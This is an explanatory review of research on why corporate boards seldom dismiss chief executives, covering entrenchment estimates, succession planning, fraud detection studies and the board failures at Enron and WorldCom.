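Boards in Taylor's sample behaved as if replacing a chief executive cost shareholders at least $200 million. Most of this reflected entrenchment rather than a real cost. Von Drathen takes two values from Taylor, a cost to shareholders of 1.3% of the company's assets and a cost to the directors themselves of 4.6%. Taylor gave Knowledge at Wharton much larger dollar figures, a total of $1.3 billion, of which $300 million was a real cost. Company size could explain such a gap, because the combined 5.9% comes to $1.3 billion at a company with $22 billion in assets and $200 million at one with $3.4 billion.

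The model predicts that without entrenchment, boards of S&P 500 companies would dismiss 13% of their chief executives a year instead of 2%, or about 65 instead of ten. Shareholder value would rise by about 3%. The gain is modest for such a large increase in dismissals because boards already dismiss the worst chief executives, and the extra dismissals would remove people who are bad but not terrible. Companies would also pay the real cost of replacement more often, and bad chief executives would still do some damage before the board identified them.

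In Taylor's model, slow learning alone does not explain the low dismissal rate, because the model already allows for slow learning and its benchmark board still dismisses more than six times as many chief executives as real boards do.

Entrenchment differs greatly by company size, however. Taylor found it close to zero among the larger half of S&P 500 companies. He suggests this may be because their directors have public reputations to protect. Bloxham (2011), in *Should more CEOs be fired*, mentions another of Taylor's findings, that chief executives seem to differ less in performance at larger companies. A board there would gain less from replacing one. Entrenchment was also lower after 1990 than before.

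Taylor warns that the 3% assumes everything else stays the same. Shareholders might accept some entrenchment at the start to attract a talented chief executive, and the model doesn't include that choice. The model also takes the count of dismissals as given. If boards force out many chief executives whose departures look voluntary, as Jenter and Lewellen's figures suggest, the true dismissal rate is closer to the benchmark and the model overstates entrenchment.

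### Real costs of replacement

Later studies using related models find lower costs, and they disagree about how much of the cost is real. Von Drathen used quarterly data from 1999 to 2008, covering 1,130 forced departures, and estimated the total cost at 2.99% of assets, or $230 million at the average company. Almost two-thirds of that, $148 million, was a real cost to shareholders. But the model fits dismissal rates badly, and those rates should determine the total cost. Its simulated rates are close to zero, while the rates in the data are between 6% and 7%.

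*How Important are Dismissals in CEO Incentives?* (Remesal, 2018) estimates that replacing a chief executive costs 3.4% of assets, or $64 million at the median company, but does not separate the cost to shareholders from the cost to directors.

| Study | Total cost of a replacement (share of assets) | Directors' own cost | Directors' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 5.9% | 4.6% | 78% |
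| von Drathen | 2.99% | 1.07% | 36% |
| Celentano | about 2.35% | about 0.15% | 6% |
| Remesal | 3.4% | not separated | not separated |

The samples differ, but a range of 6% to 78% is too wide for anyone to treat the size of entrenchment as settled.

The cost to a company of replacing its chief executive can keep the wrong person in office even if directors are entirely loyal to shareholders. In *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching* (Nickerson, 2013), companies change over time and can outgrow their chief executives, but keep them to avoid a switching cost equal to 20% of the median company's annual earnings. The switching cost reduces the median company's value by 4.8%, about four times as much as a simpler estimate suggests, because most of the loss comes from keeping chief executives who would otherwise be replaced. This loss is larger than the one Taylor attributes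 to entrenchment, and a more determined board couldn't recover it.

### A thin pool of candidates

A board may also keep a mediocre chief executive because it can find nobody better. Remesal finds some evidence of this at small companies, where boards with more independent directors face higher replacement costs than boards with fewer. Directors' loyalty to the chief executive does not easily explain this difference, and Remesal suggests that these companies lack suitable substitutes.

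Many boards do little to find possible successors. *Why Do Firms Often Not Have a CEO Succession Plan?* (Celentano and Mello, 2024) cites research showing that more than 40% of US public companies disclose no succession plan. In the paper's own data, from 1998 to 2018, companies had a plan in 34% of company-years. Celentano and Mello estimate that a plan cuts the real cost of turnover by up to a third and makes the board's assessment of an internal successor 25% more accurate. The more accurate assessment matters more to shareholders than the lower turnover cost.

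Succession plans don't seem to cost companies much, since profits don't fall when a board adopts one or afterwards. Yet boards behave as if adopting a plan cost 4% of the company's assets. Celentano and Mello attribute this to personal drawbacks for directors, including the risk that the chief executive will take a plan as a sign of lost confidence and retaliate. They estimate that requiring every company to have a plan would raise shareholder value by 3.1%.

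If they are right, directors' reluctance is partly why the pool of candidates is thin, so the thin pool is not an entirely separate explanation. However, they identify succession plans by searching companies' filings for phrases such as "succession planning", so some of the plans may exist mainly on paper. Companies also choose whether to adopt these plans.

Celentano and Mello also find that boards respond more strongly to poor performance by chief executives promoted from within under a succession plan. Directors had studied these people before appointing them, and may have needed less time to recognize a mistake. Other boards may respond less because they know less about their chief executives, though boards that plan carefully may simply be stricter.

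### Pay instead of dismissal

A board has less need to dismiss a chief executive if it can motivate them with money. In Remesal's model, the chief executive privately sees part of the company's cash flow and can hide some of it for personal benefit. Investors discourage this by promising deferred pay that grows after good results and shrinks after bad ones. Dismissal becomes necessary only when a run of bad results has used up the deferred pay, because the company can't make the chief executive put in their own money.

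Remesal uses a model, rather than a prior classification, to separate forced departures from voluntary ones. The model implies that boards dismiss 1.2% of chief executives a year for poor performance. That is less than a third of Jenter and Lewellen's lowest estimate of performance-induced departures, so the result depends heavily on the model.

The threat of dismissal can matter even when boards rarely carry it out. Among big companies, Remesal finds that the cost of replacing a chief executive is 4% higher at those with fewer independent directors. If that cost fell to the level at the other big companies, these companies could cut incentive pay by 30%, while their dismissal rate would change relatively little.

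Lyman combines Taylor's model of learning with pay contracts in *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, using data up to 2019. Entrenchment weakens the threat of dismissal, so companies rely more on performance pay. Removing entrenchment would cut average pay by 9.1%. High incentive pay could therefore be a sign that dismissal is unnecessary, or that the chief executive doesn't believe the board would dismiss them.

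Boards in Lyman's model learn so slowly that about 40% of their initial uncertainty remains after 15 years. Lyman still concludes that boards dismiss too few chief executives. But the effective cost of a replacement is only about 15% higher at less independent boards than at more independent ones. If directors' ties to the chief executive were the main obstacle, the difference would probably be bigger. A lack of information at both kinds of board could explain why it is so small.

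### Could missing information look like entrenchment?

In Taylor's model, and in von Drathen's and Celentano's versions of it, the chief executive can't alter the additional signal directors receive. The signal's errors are random and equally large for weak and strong chief executives. But directors learn about unfinished projects and market share largely from management's board papers. If the chief executive shapes the signal, some of the entrenchment estimated with the model may instead reflect directors' lack of information. This is an inference from how the model works, and none of these studies tests it.

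The earlier option calculation shows how the confusion could arise. Each of the boards below dismisses 2% of its chief executives:

| Share of variance in ability that the board's information reveals (ρ) | Cost at which it dismisses 2% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05σ |
| 0.25 | 1.03σ |
| 0.04 | 0.41σ |

Suppose the true cost to shareholders of dismissing a chief executive is 0.41σ and the board learns only 4% of the variance. The directors aren't reluctant and dismiss everyone shareholders would want dismissed on that evidence. An economist who believes the board learns 25% would infer a cost of 1.03σ, subtract the true cost of 0.41σ, and report entrenchment of 0.62σ.

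Taylor used the data to estimate how much boards know, but the estimate could be too high. Taylor found that profits are a poor predictor of dismissals, and explains this by the attention that boards pay to the additional signal. Some of those dismissals may instead have followed quarrels or scandals, or may not have been dismissals at all. The model would then overestimate boards' private knowledge, and so also overestimate the reluctance that explains why they seldom acted on it.

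Selective reporting may also lead a board to judge its weak chief executives less accurately than its strong ones. Researchers whose model assumes equal accuracy for all chief executives would overestimate how well the board knows the weak ones, and so conclude that it was protecting them.

Missing information is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It doesn't explain why the Israeli board waited so long after seeing bad indicators, or why boards avoid cheap succession plans. And if chief executives' control of information were the main cause, Taylor's estimates would imply that this control hardly matters at the largest companies. That is possible, since analysts and journalists follow those companies closely, but their boards also have more to understand.

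### Has any study separated the two?

None of the studies described here separates directors' reluctance from information that the chief executive withholds. Von Drathen partly addresses this by dividing the additional signal into one that investors also see and one that only the board sees. A typical surprise in the board's private signal changes the board's opinion 2.1 times as much as a typical surprise in profits does, compared with 2.3 times for the signal shared with investors. These figures measure how much private information influences boards, but not who supplied it.

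Celentano's model comes closest, because its board may not receive the additional signal at all. Directors choose how hard to monitor, and more effort makes the signal more likely to arrive. Celentano uses chief executives' starting pay to distinguish a noisy signal from one that is hard to get. The board always gets a signal before the first pay negotiation, so if signals are noisy, its opinions of new chief executives will be similar and their pay will vary little. The difficulty of monitoring instead affects how many independent directors remain on the board late in a chief executive's tenure.

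When the model includes monitoring, the directors' own cost of a dismissal falls to about $4.3 million at a median-sized company where five of nine directors are independent. As a share of assets, that is about a thirtieth of Taylor's figure. Celentano attributes the difference to how the two models measure directors' costs and to the link to board independence, so missing information does not explain all of it. Chief executives also differ less in ability in Celentano's estimates, so there is less to gain from dismissing one.

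In Celentano's model, reluctance and ignorance can reinforce each other. Removing the fixed part of the directors' own cost raises the probability that the board receives the additional signal by 53%. Directors who are willing to act have more reason to investigate, so some missing information may result from entrenchment. But the chief executive in this model can't block or distort the signal.

The most direct way to separate the two explanations would be to compare dated board papers from many companies with the internal reports that managers had at the time. Researchers could then check whether bad news had reached the directors in cases where chief executives stayed despite serious problems. If it had, reluctance or the real cost of replacement would be the more likely explanation. The Israeli minutes are a small example of what such records can show.

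A change in the law could also help separate the two explanations if it gave directors information without changing who sat on the board. Suppose regulators began sending their inspection findings directly to the boards of some companies but not others. If dismissals rose in the first group soon after critical findings, and the companies then improved, their boards had probably lacked information. If directors received the findings and did nothing, they were probably either reluctant to dismiss the chief executive or unable to find a better one. The reverse test would use events that change a board's loyalties but not what it knows, such as the sudden death of a director who was close to the chief executive but had no special knowledge of the business.

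## Who finds out when a chief executive falsifies the figures?

Most studies of dismissal treat a company's reported profits as true and its share price as a fair reaction to them. If the chief executive falsifies the accounts, the bad results that might have led to a dismissal never appear, so the directors have to discover the falsification before they can act.

### Dismissals before a scandal

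*Earnings management* means using accounting choices to make profits look higher, lower or steadier than they otherwise would, and much of it is legal. It often works through *accruals*, the part of profit that doesn't match cash received or paid in the same year. Suppose a company reports a profit of $100 million but takes in only $60 million in cash. The other $40 million may be ordinary unpaid invoices or sales that customers will never pay for. Researchers estimate how large accruals would normally be at such a company and treat the rest as a sign of earnings management.

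Boards seem to respond to signs of earnings management. Hazarika, Karpoff and Nahata's *Internal corporate governance, CEO turnover, and earnings management* (2012) found that chief executives who managed earnings more aggressively were more likely to be forced out, and sooner, but found no such link for voluntary departures. Their summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2012) adds that aggressive earnings management in one year was associated with a higher risk of forced departure the next, and that finance chiefs faced a similar risk.

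The link held whether companies were performing well or badly, so it doesn't just reflect boards dismissing failing chief executives who had also manipulated the accounts. It also held after Hazarika and colleagues controlled for corrected accounts and action by regulators. They conclude that boards tend to step in before the manipulation has costly consequences outside the company.

This is some of the best evidence that directors can act against a chief executive who distorts their information. But the warning signs come from published accounts, which anyone can analyze. The directors may have noticed the accruals, heard from the auditor, or distrusted the chief executive for some other reason. This method could also miss a fraud that invents cash as well as profit, because the accruals could look normal.

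Jenter and Lewellen, by contrast, inferred that boards forgive misconduct when performance is good enough. They studied misconduct that later became public, whereas Hazarika and colleagues studied accounting that was often legal and might never have caused a scandal. Boards may find it easier to remove a chief executive for aggressive accounting before there is a scandal to explain, but neither study tests this.

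### Dismissals after the truth comes out

Few people keep their jobs once regulators have identified them as responsible for falsified figures. *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) tracked all 2,206 people whom the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Department of Justice held responsible in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, and most of these had been explicitly fired. Job loss was more likely where the misconduct had cost shareholders more and where the company was better governed. About 28% faced criminal charges, and jail sentences averaged 4.3 years.

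The 93% figure covers cases in which a government agency had already investigated and named the culprits, so directors no longer needed to discover anything themselves. It also includes many people who were not chief executives. *Explaining CEO Retention in Misreporting Firms* (Beneish, Marshall and Yang, 2016) gives a figure of 88% for chief executives named in the SEC's court filings.

Beneish and colleagues studied 427 chief executives whose companies had intentionally misreported, whether or not the SEC named anyone. After investors discovered the misreporting, 244 (57%) kept their jobs. In other studies they review, turnover was 8% after innocent errors, 49% after accounting irregularities, and only 29% among founders whose companies had irregularities.

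Founders may be hard to replace, or they may control the board. More generally, Beneish and colleagues found that boards weigh the difficulty of finding a successor against the harm of keeping someone whom investors and courts distrust. A poor record before the misreporting made dismissal 17% more likely, and a ready replacement on the board made it about 15% more likely.

Chief executives were also about 15% more likely to stay when both they and the outside directors had sold unusually large amounts of stock while the accounts were false. Beneish and colleagues interpret the joint selling as a sign that directors trust the information the chief executive shares with them. Directors who had profited from an inflated share price might also prefer not to draw attention to it.

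The 93% may also be out of date. CPA Practice Advisor, an accounting trade publication, describes research by Rajgopal, Amiram and Huang on 237 cases from 2003 to 2015, when changes in enforcement priorities eased the consequences of misreporting.

### Who brings fraud to light

The most detailed study of who discovers corporate fraud is by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, which the *Journal of Finance* published in 2010. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and kept those against US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They then removed suits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, and other cases that seemed weak or didn't involve fraud by management. That left 216 cases. These are alleged frauds, because the companies settled, almost always without admitting wrongdoing.

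For each case, Dyck and colleagues read about 800 news articles to find out who had started the process that exposed the fraud. This was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, for example, they credit a *Wall Street Journal* article rather than the employee who became famous for her warnings.

The company's own management or board revealed 64 of the 216 frauds, or 30%. The great majority of these revelations came with a change of management or a financial crisis. Dismissing a chief executive can therefore expose a fraud, since the successor can open the files and has little reason to protect a predecessor. The earlier option calculation leaves out this benefit.

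Outsiders or individual employees exposed the other 152:

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 | Share weighted by fines and settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who bet on a fall in the share price) | 22 | 14% | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% | 16% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 20 | 13% | 9% |
| Journalists | 20 | 13% | 24% |
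| Auditors | 16 | 11% | 7% |
| The SEC | 10 | 7% | 6% |
| Customers or competitors | 7 | 5% | 2% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% | 4% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% | 2% |

The auditors and the SEC, whose job it was to look, together exposed as many frauds as employees did. Banks exposed none. The figure for short sellers is less certain than the others because they have reasons to hide their role. Dyck and colleagues credited short sellers with 17 of the 22 cases only because bets against the company had been unusually high in the three months before the news broke.

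Employees and industry regulators come across evidence of fraud in their ordinary work, while shareholders have to look for it. Dyck and colleagues estimate that access to inside information makes a person or organization 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud, but they found no significant effect when they gave more weight to the largest frauds. Journalists account for a much larger share of detected frauds by value than by number, perhaps because the largest frauds bring them the greatest reward.

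### What happens to people who speak up

Many of the employees who exposed frauds were well placed to know what the board was being told. At least five of those whose names became public held finance jobs, including a corporate controller, a chief financial officer and an assistant treasurer. People in these jobs prepare or check the figures in board papers.

Employees had good reason to keep quiet. In 37% of the employee cases, the whistleblower's identity stayed hidden. Of those whose identity became known, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure, or had been given significantly different duties. The lawyer for Xerox's assistant treasurer said his client would never get another job in corporate America. These figures may understate the usual harm from speaking up, because people who expected worse probably stayed silent.

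Some whistleblowers have a financial reason to take the risk. Under the federal False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. The rewards in three settled cases in the sample were $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Such rewards are most readily available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed seven of the 17 healthcare frauds (41%), compared with 19 of the 135 frauds in other industries (14%). The difference remained when Dyck and colleagues accounted for regulation and the number of management layers in each industry's companies.

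Rewards could also encourage false accusations, but Dyck and colleagues screened out a smaller share of the original lawsuits in healthcare (13 of 30) than in other industries (272 of 471). The evidence for rewards is promising but not conclusive, because it includes only 17 healthcare frauds.

Exposing fraud also hurt auditors. Half of the 16 that did so lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors at companies where another outsider exposed the fraud and 5% at large companies generally. Exposing a fraud didn't bring auditors significantly more new clients, either.

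After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act put audit committees in charge of auditors in 2002, the share of externally exposed frauds that auditors revealed rose from 6% (seven of 114) to 24% (nine of 38). Auditors may have become more willing to report chief executives who could no longer replace them. However, the Act also made auditors examine companies' internal controls, and they had just seen a scandal destroy Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest US accounting firms. Dyck and colleagues can't separate these explanations.

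The Act gave whistleblowers confidential reporting channels and more protection from being fired. The share of externally exposed frauds that employees brought to light nevertheless fell from 18% to 13%, and Dyck and colleagues see no sign that the protection encouraged more employees to come forward. Protecting a whistleblower's current job helps little if coworkers shun them or the company goes bankrupt.

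These numbers are a poor test of internal hotlines. If an employee warns the audit committee and the directors stop the problem early, it may never lead to a lawsuit and so never enter the sample. If the company announces the fraud itself, the study may count the board, rather than the employee, as the source. A successful hotline could therefore make employees look less important in detecting fraud. A better test would compare the number and content of internal reports with what later went wrong at the same companies.

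### Frauds that never enter the samples

Nearly all this evidence comes from frauds that somebody exposed. Dyck and colleagues warn that their sample leaves out frauds that nobody caught and frauds that boards stopped before the public heard of them. The first omission makes boards look more effective than they are, and the second makes them look less so.

The table also shows shares of discoveries, not the chance that each group will discover a fraud. Dyck and colleagues think few frauds, if any, can happen without several employees knowing. If at least one employee knew about each of the 216 frauds, employees were the first to expose only 12% of them. They exposed none of the frauds that never became public.

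The date a fraud came to light can be uncertain. Karpoff, Koester and colleagues (2014) gathered data on 1,099 SEC enforcement cases to examine biases in four widely used databases. In *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research*, they write that investors learn of misconduct through a complex sequence of announcements. If a database records only a late announcement, a board that dismissed its chief executive after an earlier announcement will seem to have acted before anyone else knew.

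Studies based on accruals avoid part of this problem, because they can include companies that nobody ever accused. But an unusual accrual isn't proof of fraud. To estimate how much fraud goes undetected, researchers need companies that were examined much more closely than usual for reasons unrelated to whether they had cheated.

### How Arthur Andersen's collapse exposed hidden fraud

The Enron scandal destroyed Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies. Its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully, and journalists and short sellers were searching the same companies for the next scandal.

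Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, when the extra scrutiny started, and that came to light by the end of 2003. No one had expected Andersen to collapse, so its clients couldn't have behaved better in anticipation.

The method relies on two assumptions. Before the collapse, fraud was equally common at Andersen's clients and at other companies. Afterwards, the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's former clients. If both are true, then

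share of fraud normally detected = discovery rate at other companies ÷ discovery rate at former Andersen clients

Excluding clerical errors, the published totals imply about 51 corrections of misapplied accounting rules at the former Andersen clients (14.4%) and 117 at the other companies (4.9%). The second rate is 0.34 times the first, so about two-thirds of such misreporting would normally have stayed hidden. For other kinds of case, the ratio ranges from 0.29 for frauds that auditors helped to expose to 0.52 for SEC accounting enforcement. Dyck and colleagues prefer an estimate of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which combines accounting corrections with frauds that auditors helped to expose, the two categories in which new auditors were most likely to find everything.

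The second assumption is surely too strong, but any fraud the new auditors missed would make the true detection rate even lower than 0.33. The first assumption matters more, because if Andersen's clients had cheated more, the method would exaggerate how much fraud stays hidden elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues tested it by comparing the two groups in 1998–2000 on eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting, and Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any.

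From 2004 to 2006, former Andersen clients and the comparison group had similar rates of discovery. This suggests that the extra scrutiny did not simply bring forward discoveries that would have happened anyway, since former Andersen clients would then have had fewer in those years. New auditors may still have been quick to correct their disgraced predecessor's judgments, even defensible ones, which would inflate the number of accounting corrections more than the number of frauds. The estimate based on frauds that auditors helped to expose is just as low, but it comes from only 21 cases.

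Using the 0.33 figure, Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10% of large listed companies (range 7% to 14%) were committing securities fraud in an average year between 1998 and 2005. About 41% were misreporting their accounts in ways more serious than clerical errors. Other methods tend to give similar or higher figures for fraud. A survey of 169 finance chiefs found that 18% of companies managed earnings to misrepresent their performance, and a model based on accounting ratios also flagged 18% of companies a year. Dyck and colleagues estimate that fraud cost shareholders 1.6% of the value of US listed companies each year, or $830 billion in 2021, assuming fraud was still as common then.

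### The chance that fraud costs a chief executive the job

Multiplying the chance of detection by the chance of dismissal after detection gives a rough idea of the risk that a dishonest chief executive faces:

chance of losing the job over a fraud = chance of detection × chance of dismissal once detected

If 33% of frauds are detected and the chief executive leaves in 43% of those cases, the rate Beneish and colleagues found, then 14% of frauds are detected and followed by the chief executive's departure. Using the 88% departure rate for chief executives named in SEC court filings raises the estimate to 29%. The lower figure is probably closer for a typical fraud, because the SEC pursues only some cases. From 2001 to 2014, it issued an average of 54 accounting enforcement releases a year, while shareholders filed about 220 class actions.

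Even if boards dismissed every chief executive they knew had committed fraud, they would remove only about a third of those who did, because the rest go undetected. If detection doubled to two-thirds and boards remained as lenient as those in Beneish and colleagues' sample, the risk of dismissal would again be about 29%. It might rise less in practice, because the additional frauds detected would probably be milder and boards would forgive more of them.

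Chief executives who honestly report poor results also risk losing their jobs. Jenter and Lewellen estimate that a chief executive in the worst-performing tenth of companies has about a 12% chance each year of leaving because of poor performance, or 23% over two years. Chief executives who expect two terrible years, and think false accounts would hide them, may therefore see fraud as no riskier for their job than honesty. The possibility of prison is a much stronger reason to be honest, but it too depends on the fraud being detected.

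Recent departures suggest that few chief executives publicly lose their jobs over misconduct of any kind. exechange reports that about 1.6% of departing chief executives at Russell 3000 companies were ousted amid misconduct allegations. If 12% of chief executives leave each year, that is about two in every 1,000. The example implies a higher figure, around seven in every 1,000. The frauds in the 2023 study lasted about two years each, so if 10% of companies are committing fraud at any time, about 5% start each year, and 14% of the chief executives at those companies would lose their jobs.

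Fraud may have become less common since 2005, or the estimates of hidden fraud may be too high. Some boards may also have removed chief executives over false accounts and announced the departures as retirements.

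## How did the directors of Enron and WorldCom miss the frauds?

Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001, and WorldCom, a telephone company, in July 2002. Investigators then had a rare chance to compare board papers with what managers knew at the time.

Enron's board commissioned the first inquiry. Powers, Troubh and Winokur's *Report of Investigation* (2002) examined the company's dealings with partnerships that its employees ran. Winokur had chaired the board's Finance Committee when it approved many of these dealings, so only Powers and Troubh, who joined the board afterwards, judged the directors. Five months later, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), after its staff had interviewed 13 directors and obtained more than a million pages of documents.

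### The finance chief's partnerships

Enron needed a good credit rating, so it wanted to report steady profits and little debt. It did this partly by moving assets and debts into separate entities that it could leave out of its accounts. The rules allowed this if an independent owner controlled the entity and put at risk money equal to at least 3% of the entity's assets. Independent investors were hard to find, and Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, proposed to set up and manage partnerships that would do business with Enron. The two that became active were LJM1 and LJM2.

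Fastow would be on both sides of every deal. Enron's code of conduct prohibited this unless the chief executive decided it would not harm the company. Kenneth Lay, the chief executive and chair, gave permission and asked the board to ratify it. The directors approved LJM1 in June 1999, in a one-hour telephone meeting that also dealt with a stock split, a new corporate jet and a Middle Eastern power plant. They approved LJM2 that October.

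In some of the deals, late in 1999, Enron sold interests in seven assets to the partnerships. The sales let Enron report less debt and, in some cases, a profit. It bought back five of the seven after the reporting period ended. The partnerships made money every time, even when the asset seemed to have lost value.

The most damaging deals involved four entities called the Raptors, which were supposed to protect Enron from losses on its investments. In a real hedge, someone else agrees to bear the loss. LJM2 put $30 million into each Raptor and took out about $40 million within six months. Most of the Raptors then had little left except claims on Enron's own shares. If an Enron investment lost $100 million, Enron would record a $100 million claim on a Raptor and report no loss. But the Raptor could pay only with what Enron had given it, and if Enron's share price also fell, the Raptor could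 not pay at all.

In the second half of 2000, the Raptors accounted for $532 million of Enron's $650 million in reported pre-tax profit. Powers and colleagues estimate that such deals inflated profits by almost $1 billion between the third quarter of 2000 and the third quarter of 2001.

### The controls that the board ordered

The directors recognized the conflict of interest and believed controls could contain it. In October 1999 they required the chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, and the chief risk officer, Richard Buy, to approve every deal with LJM2. The Audit Committee would review the deals once a year. A year later Fastow told the Finance Committee that Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's president, was approving the deals too. The committee added quarterly reviews and asked the Compensation Committee to find out how much Fastow was earning from the partnerships.

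These controls were mostly formalities. Causey mainly checked that the right managers had signed, Buy looked mainly at risk, and Skilling later said that nobody had required him to approve the deals. In at least 13 of the deals, the people negotiating for Enron reported to Fastow. The approval forms came with the boxes for compliance already checked.

The committees' reviews were no more thorough. In February 2000 Causey gave the Audit Committee a single sheet that listed eight of the ten deals, each described in ten words or fewer. The next year's list omitted the repurchases. The reviews lasted 10 to 15 minutes according to Powers and colleagues, and 15 to 30 according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. No committee member asked for the approval forms, which were a few pages long. The Finance Committee held only one of its quarterly reviews. When the next report did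 not arrive, Winokur assumed there had been no deals.

Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the Compensation Committee, asked Enron's head of compensation for the outside income of all senior officers. He didn't name Fastow because he wanted to avoid starting gossip. He asked twice, never received the information, and let the matter drop. A year later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported on Fastow's profits, LeMaistre and another director called Fastow, who admitted he had made $45 million. The board put him on leave the next day.

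The controls might have missed the main problem even if they had been used carefully. They were designed to get Enron a fair price, but the Raptors moved losses from one part of Enron to another, so there was no real sale to price. Causey was also a poor choice to review the deals, because his department had helped create them.

### Reassurance from the auditor and the lawyers

In February 1999, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, warned the Audit Committee that several of the company's accounting practices were high-risk. One partner wrote in notes for the meeting that many of them "push limits", and a colleague confirmed through a lawyer that the auditors had told the directors this. But Andersen also supported the practices, recommended no changes, and approved Enron's accounts every year. The committee's chair, Robert Jaedicke, a former accounting professor, testified that when directors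 asked the auditors about the deals in private, they usually said they were comfortable.

Andersen's staff expressed more doubt in private. Before the board approved LJM1, one of them asked in an email why any director "in his or her right mind" would approve a fund run by the finance chief. The partner in charge of Enron's audit agreed that it was a bad idea. On February 5, 2001, 14 partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client, and reportedly agreed to suggest that a special board committee examine the LJM deals. A week later, two of them met the Audit Committee and reported no material weaknesses. Powers and colleagues found no evidence that the two partners raised their concerns.

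Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting. Andersen had helped design the Raptors, so it could not have raised a serious objection to them without criticizing its own work as well as its client's. Most directors saw Andersen's close involvement as an advantage.

The lawyers' reassurance came much later. Skilling, who had become chief executive in February 2001, resigned unexpectedly that August. The next day Sherron Watkins, an accountant who worked for Fastow, warned Lay in an anonymous letter that Enron might collapse in accounting scandals, and named the Raptors. She soon identified herself and met Lay. Despite Watkins's objection, he and Enron's general counsel gave the investigation to Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that had worked on the LJM deals. They agreed that the firm would not question Andersen's accounting advice or examine individual deals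 in detail.

On October 8 the firm told the board that an employee had raised concerns and that it had found nothing worth investigating further. None of the directors asked who had written the letter, and according to them, nobody mentioned the Raptors.

### When the information reached Enron's directors

Powers and colleagues and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations give enough dates to compare what the directors knew with what others knew:

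| Date | Information | Who had it | When it reached the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | Chewco, an entity run by one of Fastow's staff, had too little independent money to stay out of Enron's accounts | Probably some of the finance staff who set it up | Autumn 2001 |
| February 1999 | Several accounting practices were high-risk | Andersen | At once, through the Audit Committee |
| March 2000 | Fastow was pressing Enron's negotiators for better terms | Enron's treasurer, who says he told Skilling | No sign that it did before the collapse |
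| May 2000 | The first Raptor would not transfer economic risk | Enron's finance staff | At once, through the Finance Committee |
| October 2000 | LJM2 expected a return of 51%; Fastow had told directors 18% in May | Fastow and LJM2's investors | Not before October 2001 |
| February–March 2001 | Two Raptors owed Enron $175 million more than they could pay, and then about $500 million | Causey and Buy | Apparently not before autumn 2001, though an April chart mentioned the restructuring that hid it |
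| August 2001 | Watkins's warning | Lay, the general counsel, Vinson & Elkins and Andersen | October 8 in vague terms; the letter itself after the collapse had begun |
| By early October 2001 | Ending the Raptors would help to cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion | Senior management and Andersen | About October 17, from the press |

### Were the directors deceived?

All 13 directors whom the Senate staff interviewed denied failing in their duties. One testified that management and Andersen knew about the problems and "did not tell us". Winokur argued that directors were not to blame for failing to fix problems that others had hidden from them. Directors' legal right to rely on reports from officers and experts supports this defense.

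The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that much of what was wrong at Enron had never been concealed. It listed more than a dozen warnings over three years. Directors knew that $27 billion of Enron's $60 billion in assets were off its balance sheet. The paper proposing the first Raptor listed "accounting scrutiny" as the first risk. In May 2000 Fastow told the Finance Committee that LJM2 had brought Enron $2 billion in cash flow in six months. He also said he spent three hours a week on the partnerships, and nobody asked how so little work could produce so much money.

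Powers and Troubh took a position between the two. They blamed the board for approving Fastow's role, not understanding the deals, and not demanding more information. But they thought it had reasonably relied on Andersen's judgment of the accounts, and they did not blame it for failing to act on information that others had withheld.

The subcommittee's case benefits from hindsight. Its staff picked out the warnings after the collapse, whereas the directors saw them among many other papers, often with Andersen's approval attached. The directors' failure to pursue their unanswered request for Fastow's earnings is harder to excuse, because they had identified the right question themselves a year before the collapse.

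Enron's directors may have missed the fraud because they lacked independence. Enron paid one outside director $493,914 for consulting in 2000, and Enron and Lay had donated to a cancer center that two other directors had led. Directors could remember only two votes in many years on which anyone had dissented. Lack of expertise doesn't explain the failure, because the subcommittee found that the directors knew a good deal about accounting and complex finance.

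Enron's board was friendly, and in Adams and Ferreira's model a friendly board hears more. The directors heard a great deal about strategy, for which management needed their approval, but much less about Fastow's profits, which gave them a reason to remove him. One company isn't enough to test the model, but the pattern suggests that a friendly board may get information useful for giving advice without getting the information it needs to dismiss an executive.

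### How WorldCom turned costs into assets

WorldCom's fraud was larger and simpler than Enron's. In *Report of Investigation*, Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003) found more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries. All three joined the board after the fraud became public, and Katzenbach told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2003) that none of them had been affiliated with the company in the late 1990s. They could not interview the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, or the finance chief, Scott Sullivan.

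WorldCom's largest expense was *line costs*, the cost of carrying calls and data, including fees for using other companies' networks. Ebbers kept promising investors double-digit growth after the industry entered a downturn, and Sullivan manipulated the accounts to match those promises. One aim was to report line costs of about 42% of revenue when the true figure was typically above 50%.

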